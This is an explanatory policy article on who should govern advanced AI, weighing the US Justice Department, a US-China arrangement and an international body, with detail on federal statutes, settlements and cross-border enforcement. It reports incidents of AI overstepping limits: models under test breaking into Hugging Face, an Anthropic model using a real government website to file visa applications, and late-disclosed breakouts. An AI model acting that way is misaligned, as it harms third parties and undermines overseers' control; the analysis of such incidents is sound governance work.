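# Who should govern advanced AI: a national justice department, a bilateral arrangement or an international body

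## What does it mean to give AI governance to a justice department or to an agreement between states?

Early on 24 September 2026, before receiving the Chinese leader Xi Jinping at the White House, US President Donald Trump posted about AI on his social network, Truth Social. As quoted by Business Standard, he wrote that AI would be a "big topic of discussion" that day, but that he wanted to leave it "exactly where it is". He added, "That is China's position also. Our guardrail is the DOJ!" The DOJ is the US Department of Justice, which prosecutes federal crimes and argues the federal government's cases in court. Trump called AI "Super Intelligence (SI)", a name he had announced two days earlier for use in all US government documents, although researchers reserve "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect far above the best human one.

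The message contains two claims, that the DOJ is what keeps American AI in check and that China also wants to leave AI where it is. The second claim is ambiguous, because "it" could be the technology, the speed of its development or the rules around it. The Associated Press report in Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026) took Trump to mean that both countries oppose guardrails as such. Bloomberg, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026), read him more narrowly, as expecting no moves towards guardrails at this summit. A government could agree with the narrow version and still keep extensive AI rules at home, so whether China really holds "the same position" depends on which version is meant.

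"Guardrail" is also a vague term. After an earlier summit in Beijing, in May, Trump told reporters that he and Xi had discussed "standard guardrails", but Gizmodo's *Trump Says He Discussed ‘Standard’ AI Safety Guardrails With Xi* objected that no such standard set exists. On 13 September, when reporters asked whether the industry needed stricter rules, he answered "We could put guardrails. We can do this and that", as Mint reports, and blamed "very negative forces" for the worry. A day later he said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, but, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump warns AI critics serve China, claims US regulatory power*, he also claimed "tremendous criminal and regulatory power" over the companies. On 19 September he promised an "AI Force" under the "existing Criminal and Civil Justice System", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump rechristens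 artificial intelligence as ‘super intelligence’, dismisses AI risk concerns*. On 22 September he told the United Nations General Assembly that his government would watch AI "closely through the Department of Justice", in a speech that RedState's *Trump* (2026) quotes at length. The post of 24 September condensed an answer he had been developing for about ten days.

In the same UN speech he rejected any "globalist scheme of control" for AI, a day after Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, launched a joint appeal with 20 other leaders. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) contains the full text. Among other things, the signatories want UN member states to explore a new international institution for AI. Støre compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the nuclear watchdog,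 according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The United States and China did not sign. Britain and France did not sign either, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*.

Within one week, politicians had proposed both a country's own law enforcers and an international body as the institutional home of AI governance, meaning the institution mainly responsible for making, monitoring or enforcing the rules. American officials had also just proposed to their Chinese counterparts an emergency hotline for AI incidents, which made an arrangement between the two rival powers a third possibility.

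### The jobs inside the word "governance"

The best institution to govern AI may depend on the job, because "governance" covers several, and an institution that does one of them well may be useless for another.

Governing a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, can involve six tasks. Somebody has to set rules for what the company must and must not do. Before release, somebody may test the model for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks. While the company trains and sells the model, somebody may monitor whether it follows the rules. If something goes wrong, somebody has to receive incident reports, and somebody may have to punish breaches by fining, suing or jailing those responsible. If the trouble could spread to other states, somebody has to warn their governments.

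The table shows what each kind of institution normally does about these jobs, though a legislature or a treaty can give a particular institution unusual powers.

| Job | Justice department | Arrangement between two states | International body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting rules | Seldom; legislatures write the law, prosecutors explain how they will apply it | Yes, for the two parties | Yes, mostly as standards that members then adopt |
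| Testing models before release | No | Seldom; each side may promise to test its own | Seldom; it can agree on methods |
| Monitoring | Only by investigating suspected breaches | Where both sides accept inspection or exchange data | Where members grant access |
| Receiving incident reports | From victims and witnesses, case by case | From the other government | From members |
| Punishing breaches | Yes, within its jurisdiction | No; a party can retaliate or withdraw | Seldom; it reports the breach to members |
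| Warning other states | Through police and legal-assistance channels, case by case | Yes | Yes, all members at once |

The justice department's column has a plain "yes" only for punishment, which a bilateral arrangement or an international body usually can't deliver. The DOJ's own plans fit this pattern. *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*, in The National Law Review, summarises the October 2026 memorandum that created the task force. The memorandum lists six tasks, from organising criminal and civil cases to advising on bills, but does not include testing models before release.

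The leaders' appeal has the opposite gap. It covers nearly every job in the table but gives no one the job of punishment. Its signatories ask companies for mandatory testing before deployment and for independent evaluation. They ask governments and regional organisations for common standards and shared reporting of serious incidents. They want the proposed institution to set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. So when Trump offered the DOJ as a guardrail and the 22 leaders proposed an institution, they were largely talking about different jobs.

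### Why borders matter

If every AI model stayed in the country where it was trained, a government could divide these jobs among its own agencies and would have little reason to involve anyone else. Three common situations make it hard to keep the work within one country.

A model trained in one country can do harm in another. In July, unreleased OpenAI models that the company was still testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where AI developers store and share code, as Diena.lt's *Daugiau nei 20 šalių lyderiai ragina dirbtiniam intelektui nustatyti pasaulinius saugiklius* recounts. Both companies are American, so American investigators could in principle reach everybody involved. If the victim had been a company in Nairobi, the logs, the engineers and the model itself would still have been in California. Kenya might well claim jurisdiction over harm on its own soil, but it would need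 American help to get at evidence or a defendant, and American officials might be slow, unwilling, or of the view that nobody had broken an American law. The DOJ would have the same problem if a model from Shanghai damaged a hospital in Ohio. It could bring charges, but it could not easily bring anyone to trial, since the United States has no extradition treaty with China.

Another problem is that a state that makes its companies slow down, or spend months on safety tests, may give an advantage to a rival state that does not. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, argued against a moratorium and heavy regulation by saying "we'll lose the race to China". Trump went further on 29 September. KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies* reports that he said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI at all, because it would make it harder for American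 companies to build better products than Chinese ones.

These arguments have different implications for an agreement between states. Johnson worries about restraint that only one side practises. An agreement is the usual remedy, because neither side loses ground if both keep to the same limit, though each must be able to tell whether the other is complying, which is a large proviso. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had this in mind when he warned of a "race to the bottom on AI safety", as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland*. Trump objects to the agreement itself, which makes sense if the leading country expects a shared limit to set it back more than it would the country behind. Bloomberg's report in The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, describes a matching calculation in Beijing, which sees little reason to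 slow down, partly because it is still behind and catching up.

Who is right probably depends on what the two sides would agree to. A cap on how capable a model may be shrinks the leader's lead, because the follower can keep advancing until it reaches the cap. A requirement that both sides test each model for a month before release delays each by about a month. A promise to telephone the other side when an AI agent gets loose has little or no effect on either side's position in the race. The competitive argument is strong against some of the jobs in the table and weak against others, and people who use it tend not to say which they mean. A justice department cannot solve the problem alone, because a prosecutor in Washington has no case against a Chinese laboratory merely for being less careful than an American one.

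The last difficulty concerns a model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it behaves. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access can also cut access off. If it publishes them, anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model anywhere, alter it and try to train away its refusals. A court can order the publisher to take the file down, and prosecutors can prosecute a person who uses it for a crime if they can find him and he lives somewhere they can reach, but nobody can recall the copies already made. Any check meant to keep the weights from spreading therefore has to come before they are published.

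### Binding commitments, and checks before or after the harm

Two distinctions run through every proposal for AI governance, and people often blur them.

The first is how firmly a party has committed itself. A commitment is *binding* when breaking it breaches a legal duty. For states, that duty normally comes from a treaty; for a company, it comes from a statute, regulation, contract or court order. A *non-binding* commitment is a political or moral promise. A party that breaks it may lose trust, or the other side may stop keeping its own promises, but no court can enforce it. A joint statement after a summit is usually non-binding.

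The leaders' appeal shows how easily the two are confused. *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026), an Agence France-Presse report in The Jakarta Post, describes the signatories as urging "binding safety measures". They do want testing to be mandatory, but their statement is not itself binding. Hindustan Times explains that it creates no agency, technical thresholds or compulsory testing, and that governments would still have to negotiate these.

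A binding agreement can still be ineffective, though. A treaty without inspectors can be easy to cheat on, and two governments may honour an informal hotline for decades because both want the information. A legal duty adds a definite answer to whether somebody broke it, and sometimes a body that can act on that answer.

The second distinction is about timing. Under *prior approval*, a company may not release a product until an authority has examined and approved it. Most countries regulate medicines this way. Under *enforcement after the fact*, the company decides for itself whether to release the product, and the authorities step in if it turns out to have broken the law. Fraud is handled this way. Nobody needs a licence to write a prospectus, but someone who lies in one can be taken to court. When Trump told the General Assembly that law enforcement bodies would "rein things in if we have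 to do that", he described enforcement after the fact, because the authorities would act only if they had to.

Prior approval delays harmless products along with dangerous ones, and it needs examiners who know what to look for, which is hard when the technology changes every few months. Enforcement after the fact avoids delaying harmless products, but it usually starts only once something has gone wrong. It also works only if the authorities can find a culprit within reach and impose a penalty that bears some relation to the damage. The prospect of prosecution can still prevent harm by giving companies a reason to be careful, and such deterrence is much of what criminal law is for. But deterrence works on people who can foresee the harm and have something to lose, and it is weakest where the harm is too large for any fine to answer or where the culprit lives abroad.

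The United States already has a version of a middle way. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order setting up what Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) calls a voluntary framework for assessing the cyber capabilities of frontier models. According to KSL, the government asks developers to submit certain models up to 30 days before they release them to trusted partners. The examination comes before release, as under prior approval, but the company may decline to take part. Leaving AI policy "exactly where it is" in September therefore left this framework in place, so the DOJ was never quite the only guardrail, even on the administration's own terms.

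### Which job goes where

A country can use more than one of these arrangements at once. In the week before the UN meeting, Guterres told journalists that both national action and global coordination are essential. Different tasks can also go to different bodies. Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports that the French president, Emmanuel Macron, whose country did not sign the leaders' appeal, told the General Assembly that every region should be able to scrutinise the AI systems it uses. That would put testing in several places, below the level of a world institution and outside any prosecutor's office. States can also agree by treaty on what to forbid and leave punishment to each country's own courts.

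Suppose a developer's AI agents escape from a test and get into a foreign bank's computers. The company tells a national agency, if the law requires it to or if it chooses to. That agency's government warns the bank's government through whatever channel they have. Prosecutors in one or both countries investigate whether anyone can be charged with a crime. An international body, if states had created one, could pass the technical details to other members, whose own developers might be running similar tests. All of these institutions could work on the same incident without conflict, but some would depend on others. A government might not learn of the incident in time to warn anyone unless companies had to report it, and prosecutors could bring charges only if the law already prohibited what happened.

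## What can the US Justice Department do about advanced AI?

The DOJ has lawyers in specialised divisions in Washington and in US attorneys' offices around the country. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), which is part of the department, gathers much of their evidence. Congress wrote most of the laws these lawyers enforce before anyone had built a frontier model. The DOJ's power over an AI developer therefore depends on whether the developer's conduct breaks laws written for other problems, such as fraud or smuggling.

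### How the task force came about

The department's first AI unit was set up to challenge state AI laws, not to deal with crime. Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ’s New AI Litigation Task Force* traces it to an executive order of 11 December 2025, which objected to a "patchwork" of state AI rules. The memorandum that created the unit on 9 January 2026, the Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), made its "sole responsibility" challenging state AI laws that conflict with the president's policy. Its lawyers could argue that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations override it, or that it is otherwise unlawful. By July the DOJ had moved to intervene in a lawsuit over Colorado's rules on algorithmic decision-making, according to the National Law Review's *No Single AI Rulebook but Plenty of Investigators*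 (2026).

Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, which also set up the voluntary framework for assessing frontier models, addresses criminal enforcement in its fourth section. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) directs the Attorney General to prioritise enforcing three criminal statutes, on identity fraud, computer intrusion and wire fraud, along with any other applicable federal criminal law, against people who use AI to access or damage computers without authorisation, or to commit further crimes once inside. The section creates no new offence, and its wording describes a person who "utilizes AI" as a tool, which fits awkwardly with a developer whose AI breaks into a computer on its own.

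A third order, numbered 14434 according to STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026), followed on 29 September. It adopted Trump's new name for AI for official use and directed the creation of the White House's Super Intelligence Force. Two weeks later, Attorney General Todd Blanche signed the memorandum that founded the DOJ's own Super Intelligence Task Force (DOJ-SITF).

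The memorandum, as the National Law Review quotes it, gives the task force six jobs:

- organising the department's criminal and civil enforcement on AI;
- keeping its offices from getting in the way of each other's investigations;
- recommending which kinds of case deserve priority;
- acting as the main contact for the White House group and other agencies;
- absorbing the January task force and coordinating the civil suits that the government itself brings;
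- writing guidance on prosecutions and corporate compliance, and advising on legislation that promotes innovation "without burdensome regulation".

Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward and Associate Deputy Attorney General Stephen Weiss are the co-chairs. MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, lists the members as the Antitrust, Civil, Criminal, National Security and National Fraud Enforcement divisions, the FBI, the Solicitor General's office, and a committee that advises the Attorney General. The fraud division is new, and the Department of Justice's *Creation of the National Fraud Enforcement Division* (2026), a memorandum of 7 April, presents it mainly as a way to protect taxpayers' money.

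The task force coordinates cases, but prosecutors remain in charge of them. If the task force asks, they should notify it when they open an AI-related investigation and again before they file charges or settle. ExecutiveGov reports that they may skip the notice in an emergency, such as when the public is in imminent danger or evidence might disappear, and that the process is not supposed to slow cases down. The National Law Review suspects that it will, because although it finds no separate approval requirement in the memorandum, defence lawyers now have another office in Washington where they can argue a client's case.

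The DOJ-SITF took over the January unit's staff and open cases, so it now both pursues people who misuse AI and sues states that regulate it. Prosecutors can punish a failure to test a model or report an incident only if a legislature has required the test or report, and state laws are one possible source of such requirements. If the department wins its cases against the states, there will be fewer requirements to enforce.

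### What prosecutors must prove

The table lists the main federal laws that could apply to AI. The prison terms are maximums for a first offence by an individual, and actual sentences are usually far shorter.

| Law | What the government must prove | Heaviest usual sanction |
|---|---|---|
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Intentional access without authorisation that yields information, or deliberate damage by code | 10 years for deliberate damage; one to five for most other intrusions |
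| Wire fraud | A scheme to get money or property by lies that matter, with intent to defraud, using interstate or international communications | 20 years; 30 if it affects a bank |
| False Claims Act (civil) | A false request for federal money, made knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth | Three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim |
| Export controls | A wilful breach, such as shipping a controlled item without the required licence | 20 years and $1 million per violation |
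| Trade-secret theft | Knowing theft of a secret that has economic value because its owner protects it | 10 years; 15 if meant to benefit a foreign government |
| Antitrust | Criminal: a price-fixing or similar pact between competitors. Civil: abuse of a monopoly, or a merger that harms competition | 10 years, and $100 million for a company; a court can also forbid conduct or break up a firm |

A company cannot go to prison, so its criminal penalties are mostly financial. If the statutory fine is too small to punish the company, a court can instead impose a fine of up to twice what the offender gained or the victims lost.

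Every law in the table punishes a break-in, a lie, a theft or some other familiar wrong in which AI may have played a part. None covers training or releasing a dangerous model. The computer-crime and trade-secret laws mostly protect developers and their customers from outsiders. For example, a spy who copies a model's weights from a company's servers commits a serious crime, but trade-secret law does not protect weights the company has published, because they are no longer secret.

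The fraud laws can apply to the developer itself. A company may commit wire fraud if it raises money by telling investors that its model passed a safety test when its engineers know the model failed. The National Law Review advises AI companies to expect investigators to compare public claims with what engineers and internal tests showed. A company that never says anything about safety faces much less risk under these laws, even if it is careless, because it has not lied.

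The False Claims Act has the lowest threshold because it requires only recklessness about the truth. If an agency's contract requires that a model resist certain attacks and the supplier falsely certifies this without checking, the government could recover triple its loss. An employee who knows of the falsehood can start the case and take a share of the proceeds. Goodwin's *Where Is Trump Ramping Up Enforcement?* (2026) finds more enforcement against procurement fraud than many lawyers expected from this administration. The government could write safety requirements into its contracts and have the DOJ enforce them, though only against companies that want its business.

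Similarly, a developer that takes part in the voluntary framework of 2 June and lies about something important commits the separate federal crime of making a false statement, which carries up to five years in prison.

The DOJ has been most active in export control. A company needs a licence from the Department of Commerce to ship the most advanced AI chips to China, and the DOJ prosecutes those who evade the rule. The two departments have run a joint strike force against illegal transfers of sensitive technology since 2023, initially with 14 US attorneys' offices, according to MeriTalk's *Justice, Commerce Security Leaders to Head New Tech Strike Force*. In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged two executives of the server maker Super Micro and a contractor with smuggling chips, RedState's *Nvidia, Employees Subpoenaed in DOJ Probes Into Illegal AI Chip Exports* (2026) reports. Here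 the law does require a check before harm occurs, which is probably why prosecutors have something definite to enforce. But Commerce decides on the licences, and the rules cover who gets the hardware, not how carefully an American laboratory uses it.

Antitrust law can discourage AI developers from cooperating on safety. If competitors agreed to delay their next models for safety reasons, a prosecutor might see the agreement as a pact to restrict output. The Antitrust Division can reduce that risk by reviewing a proposed agreement at the companies' request and stating in a letter whether it intends to challenge the plan, but it can't require any company to join.

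### Settlements that work like regulation

Most large companies settle federal charges rather than fight them to a verdict. They often do so through a *deferred prosecution agreement*, in which the DOJ files charges but suspends them for some years. In return, the company admits to certain facts, pays, cooperates, and promises to build a compliance programme, meaning the staff, procedures and checks meant to keep its people within the law. The DOJ drops the charges if the company keeps its promises; otherwise, prosecutors can go to trial and use the admissions as evidence. A *non-prosecution agreement* has similar terms, but the DOJ files no charges.

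Some agreements add an independent monitor, usually a lawyer with a team, whom the company pays and who reports to the department. The monitor can interview staff, read internal documents and recommend changes that the company finds hard to refuse. At a frontier developer, the monitor could spend three years checking whether the company seals off its test environments and logs what its agents do. No federal statute requires either practice, but the company would have to do both, so a prosecutor can get most of what a regulator gets, one company at a time.

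Companies that have never dealt with a prosecutor also feel some of this pressure. The Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2020) tells prosecutors to consider how good a company's compliance programme was at the time of the offence and how good it is when they decide on charges. A company that expects to face prosecutors one day therefore has a reason to build a good programme beforehand.

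On 3 December 2026 the Department of Justice (2026) announced a version of this guidance for AI. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) describes a nine-page memorandum under which companies should be ready to explain what their AI may do on its own authority, which tools they use to track risks, and how managers learn of incidents. Instructing a model to "follow the law" is not enough to prove that a programme works. Detecting a problem early and reporting it counts strongly in the company's favour. The memorandum also draws on the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a political promise made in September that calls for rigorous internal controls, so prosecutors can now use that promise as a standard for judging companies.

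But they can only do so once they suspect a crime. The memorandum states that it creates no new legal obligations, requires no particular test or record, and is not meant to make the DOJ a "general regulator" of AI.

The case against Boeing gives some idea of how far the DOJ can rely on settlements. After two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people, the DOJ charged the company with deceiving the federal aviation regulator, and suspended the charge in January 2021 under an agreement worth $2.5 billion. In 2024 the department concluded that Boeing had failed to build the compliance programme it had promised, but in 2025 it moved to a non-prosecution agreement anyway. The judge doubted that this served the public, but ended the case because he thought he had no power to refuse. The charge also depended on Boeing having a duty to inform a regulator. The United States has no comparable federal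 regulator to which AI developers must submit their models and which they could then deceive.

Settlement policy also changes with the people in office. Verret's *A Critical Analysis of the DOJ's New Policy on Corporate Criminal Enforcement* notes that every new Deputy Attorney General for twenty years has adjusted it. The current leadership may be reluctant to threaten companies with prosecution, and the settlement system depends on that threat. CBS News' *You can't put a company in jail*, based on interviews with nearly two dozen people, reports that Woodward, the task force's co-chair, has a strong philosophical objection to prosecuting corporations and has intervened in pending cases against them. The sources are anonymous, and officials who are reluctant to charge companies may still prosecute individuals vigorously. Still, a developer will consider such reports when deciding how much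 to spend on compliance.

### Who meant to break into Hugging Face?

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. If a person had done this, prosecutors would have a fairly simple case under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which punishes anyone who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation. When an AI agent does it, it is hard to say whose intention counts.

Prosecutors cannot rely on the agent's own intent, because the Act applies to persons, including companies and other legal entities, and a model is neither a human being nor a legal entity. A court could not convict the model, so it would not have to decide whether a model can intend anything.

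The remaining possible defendants are the employees who ran the test. If one of them told the agents to enter Hugging Face's systems, the prosecutor can charge that employee, because federal law treats a person who wilfully causes a criminal act as if he had committed it himself. If an employee saw what was happening and let the agents continue, the prosecutor can at least argue that the employee is liable. But if the staff built a poorly contained test and were surprised by the result, nobody intended the access, and recklessness is not enough. The Act makes it a crime to recklessly cause damage, but only for someone who intentionally accessed the computer.

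If no employee is guilty, prosecutors would struggle to convict a company by treating its AI model as its agent. Since 1909 the Supreme Court has allowed criminal convictions of companies for what their employees and agents do within the scope of their work and at least partly for the company's benefit. A railway can be convicted for what its managers do under this rule, but the rule doesn't extend to OpenAI's models in the same way, because in law an agent is a person who acts on another's behalf. The standard American restatement of agency law treats computer programs as instruments of whoever uses them. Even a court that accepted the analogy would still have to find a guilty mind, so it would have to decide whether the model has one.

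According to Smalley, the DOJ's guidance of 3 December similarly accepts that unplanned AI behaviour does not by itself create criminal liability, and it tells prosecutors to look for wilful participation or *wilful blindness*. Under the Supreme Court's demanding test for wilful blindness, the defendant must have believed that a fact was highly probable and have taken deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A developer surprised by one escape would not meet that test, but a developer that had seen one escape and then switched off its logs to avoid seeing the next might. Criminal law is therefore probably easier to apply to a second incident than to a first, so it offers little protection if the first is very large.

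Prosecutors are well equipped to find out which of these stories is true. A grand jury, the panel of citizens that decides on federal charges, can compel a company to hand over logs and internal messages and can question employees under oath. An American developer cannot easily refuse. The facts may come out even if no charge follows, though secrecy rules limit what prosecutors can publish.

Some regulators are less forgiving about intent. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees US wholesale power markets, published guidance in November 2026 on traders who use AI. Baker Botts' *For The First Time, FERC Provides Compliance Guidance* (2026) interprets it to mean that FERC will attribute manipulative trades to the company even when the software chose them, so the company can't use AI to get around the requirement of a guilty state of mind. The comparison with Hugging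 Face is limited, because a trading firm uses its software to trade and the misconduct is trading in a forbidden way, whereas nobody runs a test in order to have the model break into another company. FERC also has detailed rules for its market and firms it already oversees, while the DOJ has neither for frontier models.

For the victim of such a break-in, a civil suit may be more promising than a prosecution:

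- The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a victim sue for its losses, usually if they reach $5,000 within a year. It must show the same intentional access, though, and the Act expressly rules out suits over negligently designed software.
- A negligence claim under state law needs no intent. The victim has to show that the developer owed it reasonable care and fell short. Many states restrict such claims where the only loss is financial.
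- If the developer has an account with the platform, it has agreed to terms of use, and breach of contract doesn't require a guilty mind at all.

Other public authorities can act. The Federal Trade Commission enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business conduct, and state attorneys general can use consumer-protection and data-security laws even where no AI statute applies, according to the National Law Review. The DOJ, which Trump called the guardrail, controls none of these routes and may have less influence over a case like this than the injured company's own lawyers.

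### How far American law reaches abroad

US courts presume that a federal statute applies only inside the country unless Congress has clearly said otherwise, as it has for several of the laws in the table. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act protects computers in the United States from intruders anywhere, and protects foreign computers if their use affects American commerce or communications. The trade-secret laws cover theft abroad if the thief is American or if some step towards the crime took place in the United States. Export controls still apply after goods leave the country, so a chip that needs a licence to go to China still needs one when a dealer in a third country resells it there.

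On paper, then, US law covers a good deal of foreign conduct, but the prosecutor still needs evidence and a defendant.

Prosecutors can get evidence most easily when an American company holds it. A US cloud provider that receives a valid warrant must produce data under its control, even if the data is stored abroad. To get records from a foreign holder, prosecutors usually request *mutual legal assistance*, in which the other government uses its own courts and police to collect the material. This can take many months even between allies. The United States and China have had a mutual legal assistance agreement since 2001, but either may refuse a request that it thinks would harm its sovereignty or security. Since 2018 Chinese law has also forbidden companies and individuals in China to give evidence to foreign criminal authorities without official permission, so a Chinese laboratory would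 need approval even to share its logs with the FBI voluntarily.

The export cases show that prosecutors can get round part of this problem by questioning the American supplier. Prosecutors investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that officials suspect of passing chips to China, subpoenaed Nvidia, the American firm that designs the chips. The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas* reports that prosecutors regard Nvidia as a witness. Blanche has said that the firm is not a target, according to Vaidyanathan in *Nvidia is 'not a target of any DOJ investigation'*. *DOJ urged to investigate Nvidia over China chip smuggling* (2026) reports that in November, fifteen national security and AI policy specialists asked the department to go further and examine whether Nvidia had "deliberately blinded itself" to violations. Nvidia says it has complied with the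 law.

The method is slow. Commerce investigators began to look at Megaspeed in 2024, and Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) found no public charges as of 1 December 2026. Several generations of frontier models came out in the meantime. The method also depends on there being an American company somewhere in the chain. If a Chinese developer trains on Chinese chips and sells to Chinese customers, the DOJ has nobody to subpoena.

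Suspects are harder to get than documents. An extradition treaty obliges each country to hand over people the other wants to try, but normally only if the conduct is a crime in both. If one country made it a crime to release an untested model and the other had not, the treaty would probably not cover that offence, however friendly the two governments were. When governments do cooperate, the results can be substantial. The Department of Justice's *Expansion of Joint Task Force Alpha* credits the task force, which pursues transnational criminal groups, with helping to bring about numerous arrests in foreign countries.

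The United States has no extradition treaty with China, and Chinese law bars the extradition of Chinese citizens. American prosecutors can wait for a suspect to travel to a country that might extradite them. In December 2018, Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, the finance chief of the Chinese technology company Huawei, at the United States' request in a fraud case. She fought extradition for almost three years, until the DOJ offered her a deferred prosecution agreement and let her fly home. China detained two Canadians days after her arrest and released them as she left. Such an arrest can be legally workable, but the country that makes it may face retaliation, and a suspect can avoid the risk by staying at home.

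Federal courts do not begin a criminal trial unless the defendant is present. Even if the suspect never appears, an indictment can name him, publish evidence and make it harder for him to travel. A government that ordered or tolerated the conduct may consider these consequences minor.

### The jobs that no DOJ power covers

The department can't make general rules for developers. According to a Department of Justice memorandum on guidance documents, an agency must usually publish a draft rule and take comments before it can impose binding obligations on the public. Guidance for prosecutors skips that process, so it can only advise. The department may propose bills to Congress, and the DOJ-SITF has instructions to do so, with a preference for light ones.

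Executive Order 14409 gives the DOJ no named role in testing models before release. The director of the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency that specialises in communications and codes, uses classified tests of cyber capabilities to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The order states that the scheme does not authorise mandatory licensing of new models. The laws in the table also do not let the Attorney General ask a judge to stop a release merely because a model is dangerous. Prosecutors can seek an order against a continuing fraud or an illegal merger, but a careful, honest launch by a single company is neither, even if it looks reckless.

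The Justice Department also does not routinely monitor AI developers, except when a company has accepted a monitor in a settlement. If a developer has gradually adopted dangerous practices but has not yet broken a law, investigators have no reason to open a case.

The December guidance rewards companies that report their own misconduct, but this encourages incident reports only from companies that fear being charged. Companies have the least reason to tell prosecutors about an escape that nobody intended, because it creates little criminal risk. ExecutiveGov reports that Weiss wants to strengthen routine reporting on the technology's risks, but without a statute he can only encourage it.

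Prosecutors can warn a foreign police force they work with, and sometimes do so quickly. But their case files are a poor basis for a general warning, because secrecy rules restrict what they may share from a grand jury and a public warning may tip off a suspect. A foreign government whose banks are exposed to the same runaway AI agent needs the technical details within hours, from someone whose job is to send them.

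## Is a justice department the best home within one country?

Few people, even in the Trump administration, claim the DOJ can do every job in AI governance. The DOJ's defenders argue that other bodies already do some of the remaining jobs, and that a country in a race should leave the rest undone. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, makes this case more fully than Trump does. Since 4 October 2026, he has also chaired the Super Intelligence Force, the White House group that coordinates federal AI policy.

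### Clayton's case

On 30 September Clayton told CNBC that the country already has consumer-protection laws, product-liability laws, the DOJ and other agencies to deal with harm from AI, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. He rejected a pause in AI development because other countries would carry on. On 17 October he said that a developer is responsible if its product hacks into a website, and that Americans want to know "the government is the cop on the beat", MeriTalk (2026) reports. Trump also said that federal law enforcement can handle people who misuse AI, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task* (2026).

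General laws have often coped with new technology. Congress passed the wire-fraud statute in 1952 with radio and television in mind, and prosecutors now use it against online swindlers. Prosecutors can use subpoenas and criminal penalties immediately, whereas a new agency would need years to hire staff and write rules. If a case goes to trial, they must convince a court, so a company that thinks the government is wrong gets a hearing. A developer that breaks no law doesn't have to wait for a prosecutor's permission. The department hopes to prevent some harm as well as punish it. ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* reports that Stephen Weiss, co-chair of the DOJ's task force, wants to use its legal tools as a deterrent.

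Some of the administration's sharpest critics accept part of this argument. Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) under President Biden, says in WBOI's *Former federal regulator says existing laws already apply to AI* (2026) that laws against hacking, deception and defective products "very much apply" to AI. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, wants developers whose AI does illegal things to face liability or criminal sanctions, according to Common Dreams' *AI Firms Can and Must Face Liability for 'Dangerous, Unvetted Products'*. But Khan, in *Slippery slop*, also asks Congress to consider mandatory testing and "truly independent supervision". She treats existing law as a starting point, whereas Clayton has so far treated it as most of what the country needs.

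Clayton's comparisons fit his case less well than he suggests. He told CNBC that the government had once promoted both aviation and air safety, and that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which he chaired from 2017 to 2020, had promoted both investment and investor protection. Neither field relies mainly on prosecutors. Congress passed a law in 1926 under which federal officials license pilots and certify aircraft before they fly. A company that wants to sell shares to the public must usually first file detailed disclosures with the SEC and wait for them to take effect. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* (2026) counts more than 2,300 SEC enforcement actions during his time there. The commission could bring them because it had decades of rules to enforce, while very few rules apply to frontier AI developers.

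### Harm that no court can repair

Prosecutors mostly act after harm has been done. The economist Steven Shavell explained in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that penalties after the fact work well where companies know more about their own risks than officials do. They are also cheap, because the state acts only in the few cases that go wrong. They work poorly where a company could not pay for the harm it might cause or has a good chance of escaping the penalty.

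Frontier AI has all of these features. Developers know their models better than any official, which favours Clayton. But suppose that a release has one chance in 10,000 of causing $50 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $5 billion, so society would want the company to spend up to that amount to remove the risk. A company worth $1 trillion can lose no more than that, so its expected loss is only $100 million. If it were purely self-interested, it would spend no more than $100 million, a fiftieth of the right amount, and less if it thought it might never be convicted. The threat of prison adds some incentive, though prosecutors would have to prove a guilty mind, which was hard to find in the Hugging Face case.

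Defenders can reply that the known incidents have been recoverable, so the authorities can learn from small cases and deter a large one. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes a typical example. Anthropic was testing a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and used it instead. It submitted 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August, and the department processed none of them.

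This reply works only if the authorities hear about the small cases. Anthropic disclosed the visa applications in October. Other developers disclosed breakouts weeks or months late, some only after independent researchers had discovered them, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*.

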